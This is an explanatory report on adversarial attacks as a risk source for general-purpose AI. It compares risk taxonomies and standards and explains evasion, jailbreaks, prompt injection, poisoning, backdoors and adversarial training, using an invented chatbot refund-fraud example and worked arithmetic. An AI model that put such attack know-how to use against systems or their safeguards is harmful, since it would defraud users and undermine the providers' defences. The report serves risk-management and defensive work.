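# Adversarial attacks as a risk source for general-purpose AI, and the measures used to manage them

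## Risk sources, measures and attackers: the basic terms

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make an AI model or system behave against its intended use or reveal information that it should not. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first attacks on training data to 2006, against software that learned to recognise computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters. With general-purpose AI, an attack can affect more products, because many now run on a small number of large models and a weakness in one model can reach every product that depends on it.

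Risk managers call an attack a "risk source". *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) catalogues risk sources for general-purpose AI and measures against them, and is meant for reuse in technical standards. Six researchers wrote it at the AI Standards Lab, a research group, chiefly with the European Union's AI Act of 2024 in mind. Most of its terms come from that law or from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization.

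### Models and systems

Gipiškis and colleagues define a general-purpose AI model as one that can perform a broad range of distinct tasks. The best-known kind is the large language model, which learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it and can then translate, write code or answer questions. The tasks may all lie within a single field, so a biology model that solves chemical synthesis equations and also generates treatment plans counts. The AI Act has a longer definition, listed in the European Commission's online *Article 3*. It requires a model to display "significant generality", handle a wide range of tasks competently and be suitable for building into many other products. It excludes models that their developers use only for research or prototyping before any release to the market. In Britain and the United States, people more often say "frontier model" or "foundation model".

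A general-purpose AI system is a product that contains at least one general-purpose AI model. The catalogue's example is ChatGPT, which combines a language model with a separate content filter. The distinction between model and system matters a good deal for security, because some weaknesses are in the model itself and others appear only once someone connects it to a payment service or a folder of documents.

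The Act defines this second term more narrowly. It requires that the system have the capability "to serve a variety of purposes", so a shop's chatbot that runs on a large language model but handles only orders and refunds fits the catalogue's definition but may not fit the Act's. The European Union amended the Act in 2026 but kept its definitions of both terms and of risk.

### From risk source to harm

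The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm, and Gipiškis and colleagues use the same definition. The wording is much older than the Act. The entry *risk* (2013) in Electropedia, the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, is almost identical and comes from a 1999 guide for writers of safety standards.

The Act's list has no entry for harm, so the catalogue uses the definition in a joint standard from ISO and two engineering bodies. Harm there is a negative event or social development that brings damage or loss to people, property and the environment. The catalogue's definition of a risk source comes from a different standard, ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018). A risk source is anything that could give rise to risk, "alone or in combination" with other things. Some other standards call essentially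 the same thing a hazard.

The catalogue takes "risk source" from ISO and "risk" from the AI Act, which define risk slightly differently. ISO's document defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", measured against what an organisation is trying to achieve. That effect can be positive, so a firm's chance of doing better than planned counts as a risk. The Act's definition covers only harm, including harm to people, property and the environment. Because the catalogue uses the Act's definition of risk, a risk source in it is something that can lead to harm, whoever suffers it.

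Gipiškis and colleagues define a risk management measure as anything designed to lower risk, alone or together with other measures, which includes finding, preventing or mitigating a risk source. They give no citation for this definition. On a poster about the catalogue, they shortened it to measures that reduce risk in their proper context, which excludes defences that fail. The longer version suits this subject better because many defences against attack fail, and they were still designed to lower risk. ISO, which uses the word "control", notes that controls may not always have the intended effect.

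An invented example illustrates the terms. A furniture shop's website has a chatbot, built on a large language model, that can send refunds. The only safeguard is a written instruction to the model to check a customer's identity before changing the bank account for a refund, and a certain way of wording a request makes the model skip this check. An attacker finds the wording after an evening of trying, then asks the chatbot to redirect a €400 refund that the shop owes someone else for a returned sofa. The money goes to the wrong account, and the customer never receives it.

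The harm here is the customer's lost €400. Several risk sources contributed to it, and the phrase "alone or in combination" applies because they depend on each other. The weak check causes no harm until an attacker exploits it, and the attacker would gain nothing from a chatbot that couldn't make payments. Gipiškis and colleagues count both technical faults and people's actions or omissions as risk sources, so an attack can itself be a risk source.

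A measure could break this chain at almost any point. The shop could hire testers to attack the chatbot before launch (called red teaming), and they might find the wording before the attacker does. Ordinary software outside the model could check identity, so the phrasing of a request would no longer matter. A limit on repeated odd requests would slow the attacker down. Emailing the customer and waiting a day before moving any money would give the customer a chance to object. A cap on what the chatbot may refund would still leave the attack possible, but would reduce the victim's loss from each success.

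Some made-up numbers illustrate the last two. Suppose the chatbot holds a million conversations a year, the attack succeeds in one of every 10,000, and each success costs a customer €400. Then 100 customers lose €40,000 in total. If the email stops nine in ten of these attacks, ten customers lose €4,000 in total. If the shop instead caps refunds at €50, all 100 customers still lose money, €5,000 in total. The totals are close, but the email reduces the probability of harm and the cap reduces its severity. Someone assessing the risk might well prefer ten large losses to a hundred small ones, or the reverse. The Act defines risk as a "combination" of probability and severity, but does not require multiplying them.

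The one in 10,000 figure is also much less reliable than it looks, because attackers, unlike worn brake pads, respond to what they observe. An attacker who finds a wording that works will use it again and may pass it on, so last month's rate can be a poor guide to this month's.

None of this depends much on the legal class of the product. *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, puts customer service chatbots among the applications that present no particular risks and so face few rules or none. That is reasonable for the class, but the sofa customer's risk depends on what this chatbot can do with money.

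Measures can also be risk sources. Techniques for looking inside a model help its developer find faults, but they can also help an attacker design attacks, which Gipiškis and colleagues list as a risk source.

### The safety engineering loop

Safety engineers manage risks in a loop. Gipiškis and colleagues draw this loop for a provider that has trained a model and must decide whether to release it. The provider identifies risk sources, chooses measures against them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is not, the provider repeats these steps with other measures or a changed product. The process continues after release, when monitoring may reveal something new.

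Older guidance describes a similar process. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for writers of standards, sets out an "iterative process of risk assessment and risk reduction" under the heading of achieving tolerable risk. ISO's document on risk management lists the steps as identification, analysis, evaluation and treatment, with monitoring and review alongside them.

If engineers overlook a risk source during the identification step, they won't choose a measure against it. Formal safety engineering therefore includes several aids, on the assumption that people will overlook things. One is to hire specialists who know past incidents and can relate a new situation to them. Another is to go item by item through a long checklist of known risk sources, which makes engineers much less likely to forget one. Gipiškis and colleagues compiled their list of risk sources to serve as such a checklist.

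They also say that the catalogue is a starting point for finding further risk sources, and that neither it nor any list derived from it should be assumed to be exhaustive. The catalogue draws on published knowledge, and they expect new vulnerabilities as models start to accept new kinds of input, longer inputs or different encodings of text. The literature is also too big for anyone to claim full coverage. Vassilev and colleagues, who also call their terminology a starting point, counted more than 11,354 papers on adversarial machine learning on a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024.

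Even with a complete list, each provider would still have to analyse its own situation. The catalogue does not present its risk sources as equally likely or equally severe. The furniture shop can rule out attacks through images if its chatbot accepts only text, but it should spend longer on anything that involves payments.

The choice of measures depends partly on money and time. Gipiškis and colleagues point out that a red-teaming exercise may take hundreds of hours and several outside experts, and that its findings may delay a launch, so developers face a constant temptation to move the staff to work that brings in revenue. Some measures in the catalogue are labelled "experimental" because researchers know little about their drawbacks or still regard them as research.

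Gipiškis and colleagues think that judging whether a risk is acceptable is arguably the hardest step for general-purpose AI, since it combines a technical judgement with a moral one. An engineer can estimate how many customers will lose €400, but whether ten such losses a year are acceptable is a moral question. Gipiškis and colleagues hold that, under the AI Act, the safety team and its managers should not settle that question alone but should find out what society accepts. In a mature industry, that may mean looking up a threshold in a standard that the legislator has approved, where someone has already made the moral judgement. General-purpose AI has no such standard yet, and by October 2026 the European Commission had not even requested standards for general-purpose AI models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated briefing. Vassilev and colleagues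 decline to recommend any level of tolerable risk because they think it depends too heavily on the context.

The technical part of the judgement can also be wrong. Gipiškis and colleagues count among the greatest difficulties in assessing risk the false negative, where a provider tests, finds nothing, and wrongly concludes that it has dealt with the danger. If the shop's testers never try the attacker's wording, their clean report describes their own attempts and is weaker evidence about other people's.

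That is one reason to keep monitoring a system after release. For AI systems, the European Commission's text of the AI Act calls this "post-market monitoring", which means that providers collect and review experience from use to see whether they need to correct or prevent something. Suppose the furniture shop adds its email check and then notices a series of gift vouchers going to one new address, because the attackers have moved to a part of the system that the check does not cover. The shop then records this as a new risk source and goes through the loop again.

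### Describing the attacker

The shop cannot know in advance who will attack it, so it has to consider types of attacker. Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers by their goals, their access to and knowledge of the model, and the stage at which they attack. They leave out conventional break-ins, such as a thief getting into the shop's server through unpatched software, because those are a matter for ordinary cybersecurity. Adversarial attacks exploit how a model learns from data and responds to it.

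For generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, they list four attacker goals. An attacker may target availability, to stop other people from getting timely use of the system, or integrity, to make the system perform badly in a way that suits the attacker, as the refund thief did. An attacker may also target privacy, to obtain information such as the training data, the model's parameters or documents the system can read. The fourth goal, misuse, is to get output that the system's owner has restricted. One technique can serve several goals. The trick that redirected a refund might also have revealed another customer's address.

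Attacks are usually classified as white-box or black-box, depending on the attacker's access. A white-box attacker can see the model's internal parameters, the numbers set by training, while a black-box attacker has to work from inputs and outputs. Vassilev and colleagues base the distinction on the attacker's knowledge more broadly, so their white-box attacker also knows the training data and the model's architecture. They place a range of "gray-box" cases in between. They consider black-box attacks the most practical because these need only the interface every user has. White-box attacks are worth studying because they show how well a system withstands a worst-case attacker, including one who knows its defences.

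That worst case is common for models whose parameters anyone can download. Keeping parameters secret does not fully protect other models, because an attack developed on an open model sometimes succeeds against a closed one. Gipiškis and colleagues list this as a risk source.

Attackers differ in what they can change, which is separate from what they know. Some can alter part of the training data or the model itself. Others control only a web page or document that the system will later read. Many, like the refund thief, can only send messages.

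Attacks take place either during training or during use. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with a model's training data to change its later behaviour. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with a pre-trained model or component that other people then build on. Either method can plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

Other attacks happen while the model is in use. Evasion means altering an input so that the model gets it wrong, and researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its provider trained or configured it to refuse. In prompt injection, the attacker diverts a system from its intended use by giving it instructions, either directly or through data it reads. This is how the furniture shop's refund was misdirected.

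## Where risk taxonomies place adversarial attacks

The names evasion, poisoning, jailbreaking and prompt injection are fairly settled, but the attacks appear under quite different headings in the risk taxonomies that providers and regulators consult. The heading determines which defences a reader finds next to an attack and suggests who is responsible for dealing with it.

### Attacks in the catalogue

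Gipiškis and colleagues organize their catalogue mostly by what the provider is doing, such as developing, evaluating, deploying or securing a model. One section covers attacks, but attacks also appear in several others.

The catalogue lists adversarial examples in its part on training because they exploit accidental patterns that the model learned in training, although attackers use them against the finished model. For example, a sticker on a stop sign can make a car's software read the sign as a signal to accelerate. The best-known remedy is also a form of training, in which developers generate adversarial inputs and train the model to answer them correctly. The catalogue lists this remedy directly after the attack, followed by an entry on how it can go wrong.

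Entries on data poisoning are split between the parts on data and fine-tuning. The part on data covers weak quality control during collection and the difficulty of filtering enormous collections of web pages, which can let poisoned material through. The part on fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model to a task) covers poisoned fine-tuning data, including the pairs of instructions and answers that teach a model to follow requests. It also contains the measures most relevant to poisoning, which are cleaning the data and diagnosing which poisoning attack has hit a model. A team that collects the original training data could clean it in the same way, but would have to look for the advice in the part on fine-tuning.

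Jailbreaks and backdoors appear in the section "Attacks on GPAIs / GPAI Failure Modes", where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI. Eight of the section's twelve risk sources involve an attacker, including jailbreaks that use images, jailbreaks in unusual text encodings, and attacks that transfer from open models to closed ones. The other four don't require an attacker. For example, a model can perform worse because its input contains irrelevant text or altered spacing.

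The catalogue's attack section lists no measures. Defences against jailbreaks appear in other sections, but the attack section does not refer to them. Red teaming is listed under evaluation, adversarial training under training, and protocols for monitoring a system that may behave adversarially under deployment. Automated filters on a model's inputs and outputs are listed under cybersecurity as part of "structured access", which means that users reach the model only through a service the provider controls.

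The cybersecurity section also lists malicious external tools, which are tools and plug-ins that feed harmful content into a system. This is the closest entry to prompt injection, which has no entry of its own in either the cybersecurity section or the attack section. The cybersecurity section also includes a relevant measure, the principle of least privilege, under which a system gets only the permissions it needs for its purpose.

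The gap slows down someone who reads the whole catalogue only a little, but it could cause more trouble in a technical standard. Gipiškis and colleagues put their list in the public domain so that standards writers could paste the text into their own documents. If a committee pasted only the attack section, its standard would list twelve problems without any remedies.

They describe their categories as a search aid, not a taxonomy. They accept some overlap and think a complete list matters more than a well-organised one. That is reasonable for a checklist, where omitting an item does more harm than misfiling it. But the categories also fall short as a search aid, because someone who looks for a defence in the attack section will not find one.

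An appendix to the catalogue does propose a taxonomy, as an example. It separates harms from their sources. Harms are either direct, because they come from what an AI system produces or does, or side effects, such as the environmental cost of running the hardware. Risk sources vary along five dimensions:

- intent, which may be present, absent or partial
- the entity that triggers the risk, which may be a human, an AI or both
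- the kind of failure, which may be isolated or may come from parts that each work as designed but interact badly
- the technical attribute involved, which is either something the AI can do or something it does inadequately
- the stage, before or after deployment

Attacks have no branch of their own in this scheme. The ability to withstand them, "adversarial robustness", is a small item several levels down under inadequacy, and the attacker is represented only by the value "intentional". The scheme's dimensions do suggest measures, which is an advantage over the catalogue's sections. For intentional misuse, Gipiškis and colleagues mention usage policies and, for riskier models, customer identity checks. For risks triggered by the AI itself, they recommend human oversight.

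### Sorting by goal, by step and by cause

Vassilev and colleagues first divide attacks by whether they target generative AI or predictive AI, which assigns a label or a number to each input, as a spam filter does. They then sort the attacks in each category by the attacker's goal. Attacks on availability, integrity and privacy appear in both categories, while misuse appears only under generative AI, which can be manipulated into giving forbidden advice. Both categories also have a heading for supply chain attacks, although these are a route into a system more than a goal.

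The taxonomy uses the term "evasion" only in its half on predictive AI. Optimising an input to get the wrong response from a chatbot is much the same idea, but the taxonomy puts it under "direct prompting attacks", where the attacker is the system's main user. Jailbreaks are one kind of direct prompting attack.

The taxonomy numbers its attack classes and can list one technique under several attacker goals. Prompt injection (018) appears under all four goals for generative AI, and indirect prompt injection (015), which works through material that the system reads, appears under all of them except misuse. Model poisoning has three numbers, one each for availability, integrity and the supply chain. The index omits "jailbreak", so a reader has to know to look under prompt injection. "Fine-tuning circumvention", in which an attacker retrains a model to remove its refusals, appears in the diagram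 of generative attacks but has no number.

These faults are small, and the taxonomy avoids the catalogue's larger fault by discussing defences and their limits alongside each main class of attack. However, its scope is narrower than the catalogue's. Vassilev and colleagues leave out failures that happen without an adversary, such as inaccuracy, so a provider would need another list for those.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue organised around an attacker's steps. It lists tactics (what the attacker is trying to achieve at a given point), techniques (how they try to achieve it) and mitigations. Gipiškis and colleagues regard ATLAS as similar to their own catalogue but narrower, because it covers only cybersecurity and AI security. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a repository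 of threats that helps people identify the actors, assets and conditions behind a possible harm. Four of the six people who wrote the Gipiškis catalogue also worked on *Open Problems*, so the two opinions are not independent.

The broadest scheme is *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), from a group based largely at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It collects risks from other frameworks, and by March 2026 it contained 1,725 risks from 74 documents. It classifies each risk under two taxonomies. The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI caused the risk, whether the cause was intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains, and one subdomain is "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks". This subdomain covers both vulnerabilities and their exploitation, and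 extends to hardware and software development tools.

Most attacks are easy to place in the causal taxonomy. Poisoning, for example, is human, intentional and pre-deployment. A backdoor is harder to place because someone plants it before deployment and triggers it afterwards. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024) puts risks that span both phases under "Other". Of the risks that Slattery and colleagues coded, 13 per cent arise before deployment and 62 per cent after it. They suggest that earlier frameworks may give too little attention to development, but say the right balance depends on evidence about frequency and severity, which they did not collect.

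The domains are less distinct, and some risks fit more than one. Coders choose the most appropriate place for each risk based on how the original document presents it, so two documents about the same jailbreak could lead to different subdomains. Slattery and colleagues also have not tested whether outside users would classify new risks consistently. Gipiškis and colleagues object that the domains mix causes with effects. For example, misinformation is one domain, and failures of AI systems, which could well cause misinformation, are another. Their own example separates causes from effects for this reason.

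*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a scheme for AI audits, puts deliberate attacks and accidental failures in separate categories, on the ground that looking for attackers and checking quality are different disciplines. The catalogue's attack section combines them. Both choices are defensible. For example, an old price list in the furniture shop's files might make its chatbot quote the wrong price. This is a failure if a clerk forgot to delete the list and an attack if a rival planted it, but the model may have read exactly the same text either way. Better checks on documents would help in both cases, though the rival will probably try again.

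### The Code of Practice and its wording

The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) lists 37 possible sources of systemic risk in an appendix. The AI Office is the EU body that supervises general-purpose AI models, and systemic risks are large-scale risks specific to the most capable of them, so a small harm such as a stolen refund is outside the Code's scope. The appendix groups the sources into what a model can do, what it tends to do, and a mixed group that includes its configuration and the context of its release. Providers who sign the Code commit to considering these sources when they identify risks.

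The list does not name jailbreaking, poisoning or prompt injection. The closest entry, in the mixed group, is "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails", which describes a weakness rather than an attack. The wording is slightly ambiguous, because "removal" fits an attacker who retrains a model until it no longer refuses anything, but a jailbreak gets around the safeguards without removing them. A broad reading seems right, since another appendix gives both fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking as examples of attacks that providers should test their safeguards against.

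The list of risk sources also covers attackers, under the balance between offence and defence, which includes the number, capacity and motivation of people who might misuse the model. Tampering with training data (poisoning) appears only in an appendix on security, as something to check for because insiders might sabotage a model. The list is explicitly non-exhaustive, so a provider can't ignore poisoning just because it isn't listed.

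The mixed group may get less attention than it needs. Ziosi and colleagues found that many companies' safety frameworks concentrate on what models can do and tend to do, and consider configuration and context less systematically. Such a company could closely study whether its model knows about nerve agents but put much less effort into studying how easily a stranger could extract that knowledge.

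The table compares four of the schemes. The entries for Slattery and colleagues are the subdomains whose descriptions fit best.

| Attack | Gipiškis and colleagues | Vassilev and colleagues | Slattery and colleagues | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | Training | Predictive AI: integrity | AI system security, or lack of robustness | Not named; nearest is unreliable performance |
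| Data poisoning | Data; fine-tuning | Both kinds of AI: availability and integrity | AI system security | Not named as a source |
| Backdoor | Attacks | Both kinds: integrity; generative AI also privacy | AI system security | Not named |
| Jailbreak | Attacks | Generative AI: misuse | AI system security, or the misuse it enables | Vulnerability to removal of guardrails |
| Prompt injection through documents | No entry by name; nearest is malicious tools, under cybersecurity | Generative AI: availability, integrity and privacy | AI system security | Not named; nearest is access to tools |

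### One case under each scheme

Suppose that a user gets a chatbot to help with making a chemical weapon, which its provider had trained it to refuse.

This case falls under two entries in different sections of the catalogue. The jailbreak entry is in the section on attacks, and the entry on misuse of AI to create weapons is in the section on the impacts of AI. The weapons entry mentions jailbreaking as a way past the filters that would otherwise reduce the risk, but the jailbreak entry does not mention weapons.

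Most of the example taxonomy in the appendix is easy to apply to a jailbreak that elicits useful information about chemical weapons. The act is intentional, a human triggers it with the AI as a tool, it happens after deployment, and the harm is dangerous content. The failure is isolated, since the harm follows directly from what went wrong. The technical attribute is harder to assign because Gipiškis and colleagues intend the options in each dimension to be mutually exclusive. This case involves both a capability, because the model can provide the information, and an inadequacy, because it fails to resist the jailbreak. Although they concede that the boundary between the two can blur, both clearly apply here.

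Vassilev and colleagues would classify this as an attack on generative AI during use, with misuse as its goal and a jailbreak as its technique. They do not distinguish such attacks by the kind of misuse, here a weapon, because the same techniques often work for many kinds. ATLAS would presumably also record the technique but not the weapon, which is outside its subject.

The causal taxonomy of Slattery and colleagues classifies the case as human, intentional and post-deployment. The case's domain is much less certain. It would probably fall under the subdomain for attacks if described in a document about security, and under the subdomain for weapons if described in one about terrorism. The subdomains for dangerous capabilities and for lack of robustness also each describe part of what happened.

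The AI Office treats the model's chemical weapons capability, the vulnerability of its guardrails, and the people who want to misuse it as separate sources of risk in this case. The appendix lists the resulting danger separately, as one of four systemic risks specified in advance. This treatment is the most useful for estimating the risk, because a change in any of the three sources changes the estimate. An engineer looking for a fix would do better with the NIST taxonomy, which describes attack techniques and defences.

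### Whether an attack is a risk source

The catalogue treats attacks themselves as risk sources, while the Code's wording on guardrails names only a vulnerability. The argument for the catalogue's usage starts from ISO's definition:

1. A risk source is any element that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination.
2. A jailbreak attempt, combined with a model that gives way to it and knows something dangerous, makes harm more probable and so raises the risk.
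3. A deliberate human action can count as an element.
4. A jailbreak attempt is therefore a risk source.

How to define a risk source is a matter of choice. Few people would deny that jailbreak attempts make harm more probable, and most of the dispute is about whether human actions count as risk sources. Gipiškis and colleagues count them. One of their worked examples is a diagram of what might cause an AI system to produce toxic content, and it includes a successful jailbreak.

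The objection to listing attacks as risk sources comes from security vocabulary, which separates a vulnerability, a weakness that someone could exploit, from a threat, which is whoever or whatever might exploit it. A provider can fix a weakness but can't control the people who attack it. On this view, a list written for providers should contain only what they can manage, and should replace "jailbreak" with something like "refusals that fail under pressure". Gipiškis and colleagues themselves mention a rival definition, in which risk sources are the fundamental and structural causes of unwanted events. An attack looks more like an event than a structural cause. ISO's vocabulary, as Ziosi and colleagues report it, has a separate term for events, meaning occurrences or changes in circumstances, and a jailbreak attempt fits that definition.

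The phrase "in combination" resolves much of this. In the refund case, the thief and the weak check depended on each other, so if dependence disqualified the attack as a risk source, it would disqualify the vulnerability too. The definition also does not require a risk source to be controllable. Earthquakes are a risk source for a power station, even though its operators cannot prevent them and can only strengthen the building.

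Ziosi and colleagues explain that ISO also has a narrower term, "hazard", for a risk source with an inherent capacity to cause harm, such as high voltage, and that other risk sources may be behavioural or organisational. On that reading, an attack can be a risk source without being a hazard, which makes it less odd to put a person's conduct in the same list as a technical fault.

A particular attempt at an attack is an event, but the standing likelihood that people will attempt attacks is better described as a risk source. Ziosi and colleagues accept that these categories often overlap in practice, and a provider could reasonably record both.

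The argument succeeds by the catalogue's own definitions, but they make "risk source" a very broad term. ISO (2022), in its risk management vocabulary, describes uncertainty itself as "the root source of risk", and a term that covers uncertainty, earthquakes and jailbreaks gives little guidance about what to inspect. The objection is strongest as advice on wording. An engineer can do more with the catalogue entry titled "vulnerabilities to jailbreaks exploiting long context windows" than with the one titled "jailbreak of a multimodal model".

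### Who has to act

If a risk taxonomy lists only the vulnerability, managing the risk seems to be the job of whoever trained the model. Listing the attack as well shows that other people can help. Vassilev and colleagues record the capabilities an attacker needs for each class of attack, and these are a good guide to who those people are. When an attacker needs only to send messages, the business that runs the chatbot can slow them down. Poisoning requires control over some training data, so the people who collect and publish that data can help. Indirect prompt injection requires control over something the system reads, so the people who decide which documents and websites to connect also have a role. Fine-tuning circumvention requires the ability to change the model, which depends on how its provider released it.

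In the refund case, the furniture shop cannot retrain the language model, and the model's provider may not know that the shop gives refunds. Gipiškis and colleagues note that businesses which deploy a model can sometimes foresee misuse better than its provider, because they know how they use it. They also list reporting serious vulnerabilities to the provider as a measure for these businesses. If an entry reads only "jailbreak", it is unclear who should manage the risk, and the shop and the provider could each assume that the other is doing so.

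The distinction also affects estimates of risk. If each jailbreak attempt has a probability p of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With an invented p of 1 per cent, that chance is just under 10 per cent for ten attempts and about 95 per cent for 300, although the vulnerability is identical. If the provider halves the success rate, 300 attempts still have a 78 per cent chance of producing a success. If it instead blocks nine in ten attempts, for example by closing suspicious accounts, the chance falls to 26 per cent. Real attackers learn from their failures, so independence is an optimistic assumption. But a provider that assessed only the vulnerability could not compare the two measures.

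Providers can therefore manage attacks to some extent, as long as they control access to the model. They can revoke a user's access, check identities or release the model gradually. Once they publish a model's parameters for download, they lose nearly all of these controls. They also cannot withdraw the model, because they no longer control the copies, and Gipiškis and colleagues list this as a risk source. For open models, the claim that a provider can manage only the vulnerability is nearly true, and the provider has to do most of that work before release.

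## Evasion: inputs altered to cause errors

An evasion attack changes only a model's input, not the model or its training data. Most research on evasion concerns image classifiers, which assign a label such as "stop sign" to a picture, because their mistakes are easy to count. Vassilev and colleagues trace the idea to 1988, and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to fool neural networks, and one coined the term "adversarial example".

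### What counts as an adversarial example

Gipiškis and colleagues define adversarial examples as data "designed to fool an AI model by inducing unintended behavior". That behaviour can be a wrong label or, from a model that generates text, a toxic answer. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft cybersecurity standard from two European standards bodies, defines them more narrowly, requiring "a small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input" that makes the system behave in a significantly different and unwanted way.

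The catalogue's definition depends on the attacker's purpose, while the draft's depends on the size of the change. Read literally, the draft's definition does not require an attacker, since it would cover a speck of dirt on a lens that makes a car misread a sign. This is probably loose wording, because a note under the definition mentions "carefully crafting or selecting" such inputs.

A stop sign with a misleading sticker clearly meets the catalogue's definition. Whether it meets the draft's depends on how one measures the size of the change, which the draft's definition does not specify. The sticker covers few pixels but changes each of them a lot, and any driver can see it. A sensible test would be whether a person still reads the sign correctly, and by that test the change is small.

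A plainly visible misleading image is harder to classify. Suppose someone holds a printed photograph of another person's face up to a face-recognition camera, which a security guard would notice at once. The photograph is an adversarial example under the catalogue's definition, because its purpose is to fool the model, but not under the draft's, because nobody has made a small change to an expected input. It does fit the draft's separate entry for "model evasion", which covers attacks that alter a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs and sets no limit on the size of the change.

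Evasion attacks are common. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, an American identity-checking service, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or showed pictures of someone else. In another case, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping and blurring, without mathematical optimisation. A provider that tested only for tiny changes would miss many of these attacks.

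### Why small changes work

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) starts from a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. If an attacker can change each of n inputs by at most ε, and the weights have an average size of m, the attacker can shift the total by up to ε × m × n.

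If a model adds up 1,000 weighted inputs, an attacker can raise each input that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lower each input that has a negative weight by 0.01, so that every change pushes the total in the same direction. If 0.01 is the largest change permitted and the weights have an average size of 0.5, each change adds 0.005 on average, and together they add 5. If the model converts its total into a probability with the usual logistic function, a shift from −2.5 to 2.5 raises the probability from about 8 to about 92 per cent.

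Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of 0.5, random changes typically shift the total by only about 0.16, roughly a thirtieth of the deliberate shift. A classifier can therefore classify a grainy photograph correctly and still misclassify an adversarial image that looks much cleaner. The deliberate shift also grows with the number of inputs, and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000.

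Deep neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave in very linear ways because they were designed to be easy to train. To attack a deep network, the attacker uses the gradient in place of the weights. The gradient gives the direction in which to change each input value to most increase the model's error. Goodfellow and colleagues changed a photograph by the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, and a well-known network labelled it differently. They allowed much larger changes to images of handwritten digits, though the digits stayed readable. One network got 89.4 per cent of these altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent.

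*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found a serious problem with the linear account of deep networks, whose main assumption is that a network is linear in the region around an input. The networks tested were more non-linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The arithmetic for linear models still holds and gradient-based attacks still work, so many small changes in the right direction clearly add up, but this cannot be the full explanation. Vassilev and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that models rely on patterns in images that help to predict the label but that people do not perceive. Both could contribute.

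### Why attacks transfer

An attacker who cannot see a model's parameters can develop an attack on a substitute model and then try it on the real target. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, this often works because models that learn the same task from similar data end up with similar weights. An attack depends mainly on its direction, so it does not have to match the target exactly. In the example with 1,000 inputs, if a second model had weights of the same size but a tenth of them had the opposite sign, the attack on the first model would still shift the second model's total by 4, compared with 5 for the first.

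Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether similar linear behaviour explains why adversarial examples made for one model also fool others. They made adversarial examples against a deep network and gave them to a linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6 per cent of the time. A much less linear classifier agreed with the deep network only 54.3 per cent of the time. Similar linear behaviour therefore seems to explain a good part of transfer, though Goodfellow and colleagues accept that it does not explain all of it.

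Some attacks hardly transfer between models. Two earlier studies found that images that jailbreak one vision-language model (which takes both images and text) generally fail on others. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, attribute this to where the attack acts. Changes to the raw input can transfer because different models have learned to respond to raw inputs in similar ways, but changes to a model's internal representation (the list of numbers into which it converts an input) usually don't, because each model arranges those numbers differently.

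In their mathematical example, two networks give identical answers to every input, but the second network's representation is a rotated version of the first's. An attack on the raw input has the same effect on both, whereas an attack on the representation does so only if the rotation leaves the relevant direction unchanged. For a random rotation and a representation of H numbers, the average size of the transferred effect is about √(2/(πH)) of the original. With 4,096 numbers that is just over 1 per cent, and the effect is as likely to help the target as to harm it.

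Gupta and colleagues also tested real models, developing text attacks on pairs of vision-language models and trying them on 14 others, where success rates ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. Image attacks transferred only between models with closely aligned representations. In many of these models, a separate component converts the image into numbers for the language model, so an image acts more like a change to the representation than like raw text. The limited transfer of image attacks protects closed models a little, but a provider should not rely on it if its model shares components with an open one.

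### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, which teaches a model to answer attacks correctly, needs new attacks throughout because the model keeps changing as it learns. As a mathematical problem, it is to choose the parameters θ that minimise

average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where x is an input, y is its correct label, δ is the attacker's change, and the loss L measures how wrong the model's answer is. No entry of δ may be larger than ε. The attacker picks the worst permitted change for each input, and the developer picks the parameters that do best against those worst cases. Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial training in similar terms in 2014, and *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review and testing tool, credits later work by Madry and colleagues with formalising the min-max problem.

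Nobody can compute the exact maximum for a large network, so developers approximate it with a search that takes several small steps. With a ten-step search, each round of training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as a round of ordinary training. The model learns to resist the attacks that the search finds, but a better search may find others.

In the digit experiments, the method reduced errors on attacked images from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent and on ordinary images from 0.94 to 0.84 per cent. On harder tasks, it usually increases errors on ordinary images.

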